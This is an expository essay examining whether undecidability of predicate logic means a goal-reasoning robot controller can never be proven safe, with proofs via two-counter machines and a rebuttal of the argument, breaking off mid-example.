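# Can a controller that reasons about general goals be proven safe? The argument from the undecidability of predicate logic

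## What is the controller, and what does the argument claim?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides what to do and when to do it. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones and spacecraft too far away to steer by hand. Nobody approves each decision before the system acts, so engineers who want assurance have to get it beforehand. The strongest kind available is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system behaves as its designers specified. Unlike testing, a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, not just those somebody thought to try.

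An argument from mathematical logic concludes that one component of these systems, the part that reasons about goals, can never be proven safe. The reasoning is roughly that general goals need a rich logic to express them, and no algorithm can decide that logic. Assessing the argument requires precise definitions of the machine, the logic and the word "safe".

### A reasoner on top of a control system

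Many unmanned aircraft, satellites and robots have a layered design. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist who has spent much of his career on verifying autonomous systems, describes it in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The lower layers hold conventional control software, which keeps an aircraft level or a wheel turning at the right speed. Above them, a separate component chooses goals and plans and directs the lower layers that sense and move. Engineers may call this component an agent, an executive or a control module, but a neutral name is the top-level controller.

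Spacecraft are a clear example of this division. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a scheme in which a human operator expresses an intent, and a mission planner, human or automated, decides which tasks will satisfy it. A trajectory planner turns waypoints into position and attitude commands, and a low-level controller turns those commands into thrust or wheel speeds. When the mission planner is software, it is the top-level controller.

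Fisher's own version of the controller is a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions by applying explicit rules to data called beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a stored logical statement about the world, which may be false; a desire is a long-term goal; an intention is a goal the program is currently pursuing. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) give the example of a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings. Software near the sensors processes the raw data, and the BDI agent interprets the result as a belief, for instance that an obstacle lies between waypoint A and waypoint B. The agent matches that belief against plans its programmers wrote in advance, abandons the trip to B and sends the rover to C. The system uses machine learning only for narrower, lower-level tasks,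 such as classifying camera images.

Fisher wants the agent kept as small as possible, because formal verification takes a lot of work and a very large agent would probably be impractical to verify. He also puts the planning software in the lower modules, so the agent calls a planner, receives some options and picks one. His evidence of how common such designs are is only anecdotal, drawn from conversations with aerospace and automotive engineers, who seemed to be using them more. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop in which Fisher took part, describes a trade-off that helps explain their appeal. Symbolic decision-making is often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine learning usually scales better. The report also treats the assurance of autonomous systems in general as an unresolved problem.

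The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Fisher whether a logical agent would have to be replaced by something fuzzier or more probabilistic as machines approached fully general reasoning and planning. Fisher thought the logical agent could keep the top role, although it would grow more complex and might take in other reasoning components. The argument from logic is directed against such a general controller, which reasons about whatever goals people give it, rather than one with a dozen fixed rules for a dozen fixed situations.

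### A robot with two requirements

Take a delivery robot in a hospital. Its managers give it two instructions: bring every patient the medicine prescribed, and never enter an occupied operating theatre. Predicate logic, also called first-order logic, is the standard tool for making such sentences exact. It is logic with "for all" and "there exists" ranging over objects, their properties and their relations. The delivery requirement becomes

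$$\forall p\,\forall m\,\forall t\,\big(\mathit{Prescribed}(m,p,t)\rightarrow\exists u\,(t\le u\wedge \mathit{Delivered}(m,p,u))\big)$$

and the theatre requirement becomes

$$\forall r\,\forall t\,\big(\mathit{Theatre}(r)\wedge \mathit{Occupied}(r,t)\rightarrow\neg\,\mathit{Enters}(r,t)\big).$$

∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exists", the arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The small letters stand for objects: $p$ for a patient, $m$ for a medicine, $r$ for a room, and $t$ and $u$ for moments in time, with $t\le u$ meaning that $u$ is no earlier than $t$. The capitalised words are predicates, which name properties and relations. $\mathit{Prescribed}(m,p,t)$ holds when a doctor prescribes medicine $m$ for patient $p$ at $t$, and $\mathit{Delivered}(m,p,u)$ holds when the robot hands that medicine to that patient at $u$. $\mathit{Theatre}(r)$ holds when $r$ is an operating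 theatre, $\mathit{Occupied}(r,t)$ when somebody is in $r$ at $t$, and $\mathit{Enters}(r,t)$ when the robot enters $r$ at $t$. In English, whenever a doctor prescribes a medicine for a patient, the robot delivers it then or later, and whenever somebody is in an operating theatre, the robot does not enter it at that moment.

The predicates have no meaning until someone supplies an interpretation, which fixes what objects there are and which predicates hold of them. The theatre requirement is true under some interpretations and false under others, such as one in which the robot enters a theatre during an appendectomy. A valid formula is true under every interpretation. For example, "if the robot never enters an occupied room of any kind, then it never enters an occupied theatre" is true whatever "theatre", "occupied" and "enters" mean.

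Validity may look like a logician's concern, remote from a corridor with a robot in it, but it is where the controller's reasoning ends up. Let $K$ be a finite list of statements joined by "and": the controller's beliefs about the building, plus a description of the plan it is considering. Let $\varphi$ be the theatre requirement. The beliefs and the plan together guarantee the requirement exactly when

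$$K\rightarrow\varphi$$

is a valid formula. So a controller that wants to know whether a plan is acceptable, given everything it has on file, faces a question about validity.

### Verification, validation and the kinds of property

Verification means proving that a system meets a formal specification, under stated assumptions about its environment. For the robot, the specification is the pair of formulas above. The assumptions might include that the brakes work and that the sensor on each theatre door correctly reports whether anyone is inside. If a nurse tapes over a sensor, that assumption fails, and the proof, though still correct, no longer applies to that corridor.

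Validation means checking that the specification matches what people want and that the assumptions match the world. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction. It defines verification as comparing the design and implementation with the stated requirements, and validation as checking whether the system delivers the desired result. Validation in this sense is unrelated to the validity of formulas. The robot's requirements have several gaps that validation should catch. The theatre formula forbids entering an occupied theatre, but it permits the robot to enter an empty one and stay there while the surgeons walk in. The delivery formula permits a painkiller to arrive a year late and doesn't cover a doctor cancelling a prescription.

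The two requirements are also different kinds of property. The theatre requirement is a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen. If the robot violates it, there is a definite moment when it does so. The delivery requirement is a liveness property, which means that something good must eventually happen. No finite observation can show that it has been violated, because medicine that has not arrived by midnight might still arrive at dawn. A robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies the theatre requirement but delivers no medicine. If the hospital sets a thirty-minute deadline, the delivery requirement becomes a safety property, because missing the deadline is a bad event that happens at a definite moment.

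A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct yes or no. Whether a given floor plan has a route from the pharmacy to ward 4 that avoids theatre 2 is decidable, because the plan has finitely many corridors and a search that crosses off each one has to finish. A class of questions is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when it is no. Validity in predicate logic is semi-decidable but not decidable. Renkhoff and colleagues give the example of truth trees, a method that splits a formula into cases. It can establish that a first-order formula is valid, but it may never stop on an invalid one. If the robot's software has spent ten minutes searching for a proof that a plan keeps it out of occupied theatres, we can't tell from the elapsed time whether the proof is long or doesn't exist.

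### Who claims what

The remark closest to the argument comes from Emil Vassev, a software engineering researcher at Lero, the Irish Software Engineering Research Centre, who had worked on autonomous systems for space missions. In a 2014 interview, MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser asked how far existing methods could give deductive guarantees, meaning complete proofs, rather than only probabilistic ones. Vassev replied that "deductive guarantees can be provided only for simple safety properties", because the complete proof often fails to terminate. He attributed this mainly to first-order logic being only semi-decidable, which limits how much of the proving a machine can do unaided. His example was a self-driving car that must slow to 20 miles per hour when passing a school. He thought the complete proof might not be achieved even with all the necessary rules written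 down.

Vassev's claim is narrow. He was describing the logic in which engineers prove things about the car, and he said nothing there about the logic the car itself reasons in. He was also describing what automated proving delivers in practice. He guessed that formal methods combined with testing might give "up to 99%" of a safety guarantee, and he wanted more work on automated proof in decidable logics. He did say that complete safety is impossible, but because a car drives through an open and unpredictable world. He did not claim in the interview that a controller reasoning about goals can never be proven safe.

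Other authors have come closer to that claim, which has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every controller, whether it is safe. The strong version is that no controller that reasons about general goals can ever be proven safe by any method.

Several works defend only the weak version. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard for its outputs, but adds that one can construct models that provably do. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a variant about formal systems, which is that no fixed formal system can certify all acceptable behaviours once their descriptions become complex enough.

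Armando Tacchella, a computer engineer at the University of Genoa, took a more practical approach in MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (2014). He thought that verification before deployment would probably not be enough by itself to keep a strongly autonomous robot safe. His reasons included the undecidability of expressive logics, the huge number of states to check, and the difficulty of foreseeing what the robot will encounter. He recommended adding monitors that run alongside the robot, which suggests he didn't think assurance was hopeless.

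The strong conclusion also has defenders who argue for it on other grounds. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) calls artificial intelligence "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". He argues mainly that whatever checks a proof must itself be checked, and so on without end, which leaves only degrees of confidence. This regress applies to every mathematical proof as much as to robots. He also quotes Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh, two researchers in formal methods, as saying that many of the problems underlying the verification of AI are likely to be undecidable, but this is only one of several supporting remarks.

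Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, discusses Fisher's design by name. He proves a weak-version theorem, that no general automated procedure can verify whether an arbitrary agent always obeys a given set of rules, and says that this does not rule out proof by hand for a particular agent. He concludes with a much stronger claim, that for general artificial intelligence nobody can achieve "certainty or proof" that the outcomes will be good, mostly because no model captures the physical world completely. He objects that verifying a layered design covers the controller's intentions but not what happens when motors and people are involved. He sides with Fisher on logic, though, and supposes that the controller avoids the computability problem, partly because it contains only first-order relationships. The argument from predicate logic is that this same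 feature makes it impossible to prove the controller safe.

The most ambitious recent statement of the argument is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). He argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and in a feasible amount of time. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem about first-order formulas that hold in all finite worlds, along with theorems about arbitrary programs and the incompleteness of arithmetic. He grants that an algorithm can in principle certify one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, but denies that a certificate can cover every finite configuration or remain valid while the system rewrites itself.

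None of these authors argues from predicate logic alone that a goal-reasoning controller can never be proven safe. That argument combines Vassev's observation about first-order logic with a conclusion like Jilk's or Yampolskiy's. The inference connecting them is common enough to attract rebuttals. For example, *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) treats the step from undecidability to "no proof of safety" as a misreading.

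### The argument, step by step

Put as strongly as its materials allow, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A controller that pursues general goals has to reason in predicate logic.
2. Predicate logic is undecidable: no algorithm correctly settles, for every formula, whether it is valid.
3. So nobody can completely check the controller's reasoning.
4. So nobody can prove the controller safe.

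The case for line 1 starts from the word "every" in the delivery requirement. If the hospital had forty patients and never admitted another, a programmer could replace "for all patients" with forty separate sentences and do without the quantifier. But the robot's instruction also covers patients admitted tomorrow and medicines first stocked next year, which the programmer can't list in advance. Goals that people state in general terms usually cover such cases. Agent programming offers some support. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) uses first-order logic to formalise programs in GOAL, a language in which a program's state consists of beliefs and goals. The formalisation includes multiple goals, multiple agents and the messages between them.

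Line 2 is the logical result, and it applies to the robot through the formula $K\rightarrow\varphi$. Each time the controller's beliefs change, $K$ changes, and whether the plan still guarantees the requirement becomes a new question. The result implies that no procedure can answer all such questions.

Line 3 concerns the people checking the controller. To check its reasoning completely, they would have to establish that, for every set of beliefs it might ever hold, it draws the right conclusions before it has to act. But which conclusions are right depends on which formulas are valid, and by line 2 no algorithm can decide that in general. This difficulty arises for at least one family of robot programs, those written in Golog. The language's designers defined its meaning in logic, so engineers can verify a program in the same representation that controls the robot. According to *Towards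 Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), verifying Golog programs is undecidable in general, so an early verifier did not always terminate, though later work found restricted forms of the language for which verification is decidable.

Line 4 depends on a proof of safety covering every room and every moment, since the theatre requirement begins with "for all rooms" and "for all moments". If part of the controller's reasoning has not been checked, nobody has ruled out that this part leads the robot to conclude that theatre 2 is empty and go in.

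The conclusion in line 4 is far stronger than the usual complaint that formal verification costs too much. Fisher's worry about large agents is a complaint of the usual kind, and better tools or more money would ease it. But if this argument is sound, no budget, better prover or future AI could supply the missing proof. That impossibility follows from line 2, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936.

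## Why can no algorithm decide predicate logic?

### The decision problem

In a 1928 logic textbook, the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed what came to be regarded as the main problem of the subject. They wanted a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula of predicate logic is valid. Logicians still call this the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Hilbert and Ackermann also gave an equivalent version, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, which means that at least one interpretation makes it true. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a method for solving either version also solves the other.

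The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains why people wanted such a method so badly. A mathematician who looks for a proof and fails learns little, because a proof may still exist. A decision method would end the uncertainty. By the early 1930s logicians had methods for several restricted kinds of formula, and Hilbert expected a general one to follow. Others, including John von Neumann, doubted it. Von Neumann thought no general method existed, but admitted in 1927 that he had no idea how to prove that.

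Validity looks hopeless to check directly, because it concerns every possible interpretation, including those with infinitely many objects. A computer can handle proofs, which are finite lists of formulas in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, from his 1929 doctoral dissertation, shows that every valid formula has a proof. The converse, called soundness, is easier to show. The axioms are valid and the rules preserve validity, so only valid formulas have proofs. The valid formulas and the provable formulas are therefore the same, and Hilbert and Ackermann's problem becomes deciding which formulas have proofs.

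The negative answers came in 1936. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, needed barely two pages because he had already shown that no method decides provability in certain logical systems containing some arithmetic. A formula $Q$ is provable in one such system exactly when a formula of the form "axioms → $Q$", where the axioms are the system's arithmetical ones, is provable in pure predicate logic. A method for deciding predicate logic would therefore also decide provability in that system.

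For each of his idealised computers, Turing (1936) wrote a formula in *On Computable Numbers* that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. He had already proved that no general method determines whether a machine ever prints a 0, so no general method determines whether a formula is provable.

Turing showed that no Turing machine can decide predicate logic. The conclusion that no algorithm can do so also requires Turing's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step method. Almost all logicians accept the thesis, but an argument about robots hardly depends on it, because a robot's controller is a computer program and a Turing machine can simulate any computer program.

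### A machine with two counters

Turing's formulas must describe every symbol on a tape, and Büchi called the construction "rather involved" in *Turing-Machines and the Entscheidungsproblem* (1962). Modern textbooks often use a much simpler device, the two-counter machine. Readers usually learn of it from Marvin Minsky's work, but Börger and Glaschick report in *Logic and Machines* that Dieter Rödding, a logician in Münster, had arrived at it earlier.

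The machine has two counters, $x$ and $y$. Each holds a whole number, 0 or more, with no upper limit. A finite program consists of numbered states, one of which is the halting state. Every other state has one instruction, of one of two kinds:

- **Increment:** add 1 to a counter and go to a given state.
- **Test and decrement:** if a counter is 0, go to one given state; otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to another.

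The machine starts in state 0 with both counters at 0, and it stops if it reaches the halting state.

A program with only two counters, $x$ and $y$, can compute anything a Turing machine can, because one counter can store several numbers. For example, a counter holding $2^a\cdot 3^b\cdot 5^c$ stores $a$, $b$ and $c$. To add 1 to $a$, the program doubles $x$ by repeatedly subtracting 1 from $x$ and adding 2 to $y$ until $x$ is 0, then moving the total back to $x$. To test whether $a$ is 0, it checks whether $x$ is divisible by 2. A whole tape of symbols can be encoded as a single number in this way. Ben-Ari (2012), in *First-Order Logic*, remarks that these machines are even more impractical than Turing machines, but only the theoretical equivalence matters here.

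No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose an algorithm $H$ could do this. We could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program, uses $H$ to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if $H$ answers "halts" and stopping if $H$ answers "runs forever". When $D$ is given its own text, it does the opposite of what $H$ predicts, so $H$ is wrong. The result also holds for two-counter machines, because they can imitate every program, and a two-counter program can load any input by a series of increments.

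### Turning the machine into a formula

The remaining step is to express the machine's behaviour in predicate logic. Chennai Mathematical Institute's *Undecidability of First Order Logic* (2015), a set of lecture notes, gives the construction in full. It uses a predicate $R_q(x,y)$ for each state $q$, which means that the machine reaches state $q$ with counters $x$ and $y$. It also uses a constant $0$ and a function $s$, where $s(x)$ is the number after $x$, so $s(s(0))$ stands for 2.

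The starting position is simply

$$R_0(0,0).$$

If the instruction in state $q$ is "add 1 to $x$ and go to state $r$", its formula is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(R_q(x,y)\rightarrow R_r(s(x),y)\big).$$

If the instruction is "if $x$ is 0, go to state $r$; otherwise subtract 1 from $x$ and go to state $t$", its formula has a part for each case:

$$\forall y\,\big(R_q(0,y)\rightarrow R_r(0,y)\big)\;\wedge\;\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(R_q(s(x),y)\rightarrow R_t(x,y)\big).$$

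In the second part, the counter holds $s(x)$, one more than some number $x$, and the machine continues with the counter at $x$. Instructions for the other counter swap the roles of $x$ and $y$.

Now join all the instruction formulas with "and", call the result $I_M$ for a machine $M$, and let $h$ be the halting state. The formula for the whole machine is

$$F_M:\qquad \big(R_0(0,0)\wedge I_M\big)\rightarrow\exists x\,\exists y\,R_h(x,y).$$

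In English, $F_M$ means that if the machine $M$ starts at zero and follows its instructions, it reaches the halting state with some values in its counters. We need to prove that $F_M$ is valid exactly when $M$ halts.

**If the machine halts, the formula is valid.** Take any interpretation. Its objects may be numbers, patients or colours, and $s$ may be any function on them. If the left side of the arrow is false, the implication is true. So suppose the left side is true. Then $R_0(0,0)$ is true, which matches the machine's starting position. Now suppose that at some step the machine is in state $q$ with counters $a$ and $b$, and that $R_q(a,b)$ is true. Here $a$ is short for $s$ applied $a$ times to 0. The formula for the instruction in state $q$ is also true, and it implies the corresponding statement about the machine's next position. It follows, step by step, that the statement for every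 position in the run is true. Since the run ends in state $h$ after finitely many steps, $R_h(c,d)$ is true for some $c$ and $d$, which makes the right side true.

A strange interpretation may make other statements true. For example, if $s(0)$ is the same object as 0, both parts of a test formula can apply at once. The proof still works, because the right side only needs one halting position. *First-Order Logic Undecidability*, a set of slides from the Technical University of Munich, gives a slightly harder proof that uses machines that can test whether two counters are equal. Those formulas need extra axioms to keep different numbers distinct.

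**If the formula is valid, the machine halts.** A valid formula is true under every interpretation, so we can choose a convenient one. Let the objects be the whole numbers from 0 up, let $s$ add 1, and let $R_q(a,b)$ be true exactly when $M$ reaches state $q$ with counters $a$ and $b$. The starting formula is true, and so is every instruction formula, since each describes a move that $M$ makes. The left side of $F_M$ is therefore true, and because $F_M$ is valid, the right side is too. Under this interpretation, that means $M$ reaches its halting state.

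If an algorithm could decide validity, we could solve the halting problem by writing out $F_M$ mechanically and running the algorithm on it. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can decide validity. There is very little doubt about this result. Forster, Kirst and Smolka, in *On Synthetic Undecidability in Coq, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, formalised a version of the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step.

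The proof also needs only a small part of predicate logic. $F_M$ consists of a starting fact, some if-then rules and a goal, which Ben-Ari points out is the form of a logic program. People often write rules like these for robots. Kirst and Hermes (2021) showed that predicate logic is undecidable even without functions such as $s$ and with only a single relation between two objects.

### From halting to reaching a goal

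The proof would be the same if we called $h$ the state in which a robot has achieved its goal instead of a halting state.

Suppose the hospital robot from the previous section also looks after a supply room. Let $x$ be the number of full boxes of gloves and $y$ the number of empty boxes waiting for collection, and let each state be a step in the robot's routine. Collecting a delivery adds 1 to $x$. At another step, the robot checks whether any full boxes remain, then takes one if they do and goes to place an order if they don't. If $h$ is the step at which every ward has its gloves, then $F_M$ is true under every interpretation exactly when the routine reaches that step. $F_M$ also has the form $K\rightarrow\varphi$ from the previous section, where $K$ contains the starting position and the descriptions of the actions, and $\varphi$ is the goal.

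A planner that could always determine whether a routine of this kind leads to the goal would therefore solve the halting problem. Most planners also have to choose between actions, but their task is still undecidable because it includes routines with no choices as a special case.

The argument depends on the counters being unlimited, because a known limit on the size of the world makes the question decidable. If the room holds at most 200 boxes of each kind and the routine has ten steps, there are only 10 × 201 × 201 = 404,010 possible situations. The planner can follow the routine until it either reaches the goal or repeats a situation, and after a repeat the routine will loop forever.

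### A search that stops only for one answer

Although no algorithm decides whether a formula is valid, a simple search can confirm the valid ones. The search lists all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a proof of the formula. Checking a string is mechanical, and by the completeness theorem every valid formula has a proof. The search therefore stops whenever the formula is valid, so validity is semi-decidable. Practical theorem provers search far more efficiently, but they too can run forever when the formula is invalid.

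Two small machines show what happens. The countdown machine has this program:

- State 0: add 1 to $x$ and go to state 1.
- State 1: if $x$ is 0, go to state 2, the halting state; otherwise subtract 1 from $x$ and stay in state 1.

A prover working forward from the starting position derives

$$R_0(0,0),\quad R_1(s(0),0),\quad R_1(0,0),\quad R_2(0,0).$$

The last of these shows that the machine reaches state 2, so the countdown machine's formula is valid and the search ends after three steps.

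Now change state 1 so that it tests the wrong counter: if $y$ is 0, go back to state 0; otherwise subtract 1 from $y$ and go to state 2. Call this the runaway machine. Since $y$ starts at 0 and nothing ever adds to it, the machine can't reach state 2. The prover derives

$$R_0(0,0),\quad R_1(s(0),0),\quad R_0(s(0),0),\quad R_1(s(s(0)),0),\quad\ldots$$

and each trip round the loop yields a new statement with a larger $x$. The formula is invalid, but this search never finds that out.

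A person can see the problem immediately, and a better program could detect it by searching for counterexamples as well as proofs. A counterexample is an interpretation that makes the formula false. Here a world with two objects is enough. Let them be 0 and "more than 0", and let $s$ of either object be "more than 0". Make $R_0$ true whenever $y$ is 0, make $R_1$ true whenever $x$ is "more than 0" and $y$ is 0, and make $R_2$ always false. All the instructions hold in this world, but the machine never reaches state 2. A program that tried every small world would soon find this one and report that the formula is invalid.

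That doesn't work in general, because some invalid formulas have no finite counterexample. Consider moments in time, with $t<u$ meaning that $u$ is later than $t$:

$$\big(\forall t\,\exists u\,(t<u)\;\wedge\;\forall t\,\forall u\,\forall v\,(t<u\wedge u<v\rightarrow t<v)\big)\rightarrow\exists t\,(t<t).$$

The sentence "If every moment has a later one, and 'later than' is transitive, then some moment is later than itself" is false of the whole numbers in their usual order but true in every finite world. If you start at any moment in a finite world and keep moving to a later one, you must eventually return to a moment you have already visited, and by transitivity that moment is later than itself. A search for a counterexample among finite worlds would therefore go on forever.

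No search can identify every invalid formula. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for proofs. One of the two would always stop, and we would have an algorithm that decides validity, which is impossible. The University of Siegen's *Logic II* uses this argument to show that the satisfiable formulas are not even semi-decidable. So any program that never gives a wrong answer must run forever, or give up, on some invalid formulas.

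A time limit doesn't help either, because no algorithm can compute one that is long enough for every valid formula. If an algorithm could compute a maximum length for each valid formula's shortest proof, a prover could search up to that length and answer "invalid" if it found no proof. That would decide validity, which no algorithm can do.

This imbalance affects how logicians build their proofs. *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs* (2026) uses two-counter machines to show that a logic for reasoning about programs is undecidable, again with a formula that is valid exactly when the machine halts. The proof could not use a formula that is valid exactly when the machine runs forever. Valid formulas in that logic can be listed one after another, so a search through the list would eventually identify every machine that never halts, and no search can do that.

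### Finite worlds of unknown size

Predicate logic remains undecidable even if the robot considers only finite worlds, such as hospitals with finitely many rooms and patients. In 1950 the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether it is true in all finite worlds. Gumbau Mezquita's argument about general AI partly relies on this theorem.

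The usual proof also describes a machine, but this time the formula describes a complete run, in which the machine is in its starting position at the first moment, carries out one instruction between each moment and the next, and has halted at the last moment. If the machine halts, its run supplies a finite world in which the formula is true. If it never halts, the formula is true in no finite world, because the machine would still be running at the last moment. An algorithm that could tell whether a formula is true in some finite world would therefore solve the halting problem. So would an algorithm that could tell whether a formula is true in all finite worlds, since a formula is true in some finite world exactly when its negation is not true in all of them.

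In *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021) used a computer to check a proof of the theorem that starts from a different problem, a puzzle about matching strings of symbols. They also confirmed that a single relation between two objects, such as "earlier than", is enough to make the logic undecidable.

Restricting attention to finite worlds changes which answers a search can confirm. For any formula, there are only finitely many essentially different worlds with a given number of objects, and a computer can check the formula in each. If the formula is false in some finite world, checking worlds in order of size will eventually find one where it is false. But no search can confirm every formula that is true in all finite worlds, because running the two searches together would decide whether a formula is true in all finite worlds, which no algorithm can do.

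| Question | Search that stops if the answer is yes | Search that stops if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula true in every world? | Search for a proof | None exists |
| Is the formula true in every finite world? | None exists | Search for a finite counterexample |

As Kirst and Larchey-Wendling note, it follows that no proof system can prove exactly the formulas that are true in all finite worlds. The robot loses more than it gains from this exchange, because the answer it needs to confirm is yes, meaning that the plan satisfies the theatre requirement in every finite hospital that fits its beliefs. It can still use ordinary proofs, because a formula true in every world is true in every finite one. But some plans may be acceptable only because hospitals are finite, as with the formula about moments in time, and no search is guaranteed to confirm all of those plans.

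The robot can't decide every formula because it doesn't know how large the world may be. No algorithm can compute, for every formula, a size beyond which the robot can stop looking for counterexamples. If one could, the robot could decide any formula by checking all worlds up to that size.

### How this differs from Gödel's incompleteness theorem

People often confuse undecidability with Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, partly because Gödel also proved the completeness theorem and the names of his two theorems suggest that they conflict. "Complete" has a different meaning in each theorem. A proof system for predicate logic is complete because every valid formula has a proof. A set of axioms is complete if, for every sentence in its language, the axioms prove either that sentence or its negation. Gödel showed that axioms for the arithmetic of whole numbers are not complete in this second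 sense if they are consistent, strong enough, and can be listed by a computer.

Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that sentences about numbers could also be sentences about proofs. He constructed a sentence that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. If the system proved this sentence, the sentence would be false, and the system could also prove its negation, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of the sentence, so the sentence is true.

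This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof only for sentences that are true under every interpretation that makes the axioms true. The sentence here is true of the ordinary whole numbers but false under another such interpretation, so it doesn't follow from the axioms.

Turing stressed that his result was "quite different" from Gödel's. A system is incomplete if it can neither prove nor refute some particular sentence, which a stronger system may well prove. Undecidability applies to an infinite class of questions and means that no single method answers them all. After Gödel's 1931 result, it was still conceivable that a mechanical procedure could sort every sentence into those a system proves, those it refutes and those it leaves open, but Church and Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

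The results are still connected. Turing observed that if every formula were either provable or refutable, a machine could list all proofs until it reached one of the formula or its negation, which would solve the decision problem. The results are also connected in the other direction, though nobody noticed this for more than thirty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Martin Davis pointed out in 1965 that Gödel's 1931 theorem was already enough to prove that predicate logic is undecidable.

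If the hospital robot's beliefs and plan imply that it will never enter an occupied theatre, the completeness theorem guarantees that a proof of this exists.

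## Does it follow that such a controller cannot be proven safe?

It doesn't follow. Church and Turing's theorem is correct, but it concerns every formula at once, while a proof of safety concerns one robot. The argument runs together three questions:

- Can a controller correctly answer every query, meaning every question of whether some beliefs $K$ guarantee some requirement $\varphi$?
- Can one algorithm correctly judge, for every possible controller, whether it is safe?
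- Is there a proof that this controller meets this requirement?

Because predicate logic is undecidable, no controller can answer every query. Related theorems about arbitrary programs show that no algorithm can determine, for every controller, whether it is safe. But whether a particular hospital robot can be proven safe depends on how its programmers built it, and they can build it with the proof in mind.

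The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge makes a similar distinction in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a reply to a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. CSER accepts that no procedure can check every program for safety, but thinks the paper explained its conclusions poorly. People can still reason about the safety of individual programs and design AI systems to behave predictably.

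### The order of "every" and "some"

Say that an algorithm fails on a formula if it gives the wrong answer about the formula's validity or never gives one. With $A$ ranging over algorithms and $F$ over formulas, undecidability means

$$\forall A\,\exists F\,(A\text{ fails on }F).$$

Each algorithm fails on some formula, and different algorithms may fail on different ones. To reach a case that is beyond all methods, the argument needs

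$$\exists F\,\forall A\,(A\text{ fails on }F),$$

which means that every algorithm fails on the same formula. Swapping the quantifiers like this is a fallacy. No nurse can work every shift in a hospital, so for every nurse there is a shift which that nurse doesn't work. It doesn't follow that some shift has no nurse.

The swapped statement is false. One program can print "valid" for every input, and another can print "invalid" for every input. For any given formula, one of these programs is right, even if nobody knows which. Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable.

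A program can give the right answer by luck without proving it, so a defender of the argument might talk about proofs instead of algorithms. No search can identify every invalid formula. Therefore, any fixed proof system that never proves a falsehood, and whose proofs a computer can check, has no proof of invalidity for some invalid formulas.

That still doesn't support the argument's conclusion. A stronger system may settle the open cases, and we have no reason to think the hospital robot is one of them. The countdown machine and the runaway machine both belong to a class that no algorithm can decide, yet a few lines of reasoning show that the countdown machine halts and the runaway machine doesn't.

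### A robot that calls a theorem prover

An example shows that the argument's first two lines can be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose the hospital robot reasons in unrestricted predicate logic. Its managers can give it any goal they can write in that logic, and it evaluates its plans by calling a first-order theorem prover. The building has 60 locations, counting each room and each stretch of corridor, and 3 of them are operating theatres. A sensor in each theatre reads "occupied" or "empty".

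The robot works in steps, and each step has four stages:

1. **Propose.** The reasoner proposes a move to a neighbouring location. It also writes a formula $K\rightarrow\varphi$, which means that its beliefs and the move together guarantee whatever it is currently trying to achieve.
2. **Prove.** The prover searches for a proof of the formula for at most two seconds, while the robot stands still.
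3. **Filter.** If the prover reports a proof, the robot keeps the proposal. If not, the proposal becomes "wait".
4. **Look up.** The robot reads the theatre sensors and consults a fixed table, which lists the permitted moves for each location and each combination of sensor readings. If the proposed move is on the list, the robot makes it. Otherwise it waits.

Let $l_n$ be the robot's location at the start of step $n$, let $c_n$ be the proposal that reaches the look-up stage, and let $O_n$ be the set of theatres whose sensors then read "occupied". Let $T(l,O)$ be the table's list of permitted moves for location $l$ and readings $O$. The robot's movement follows the rule

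$$l_{n+1}=\begin{cases}c_n & \text{if } c_n\in T(l_n,O_n),\\ l_n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

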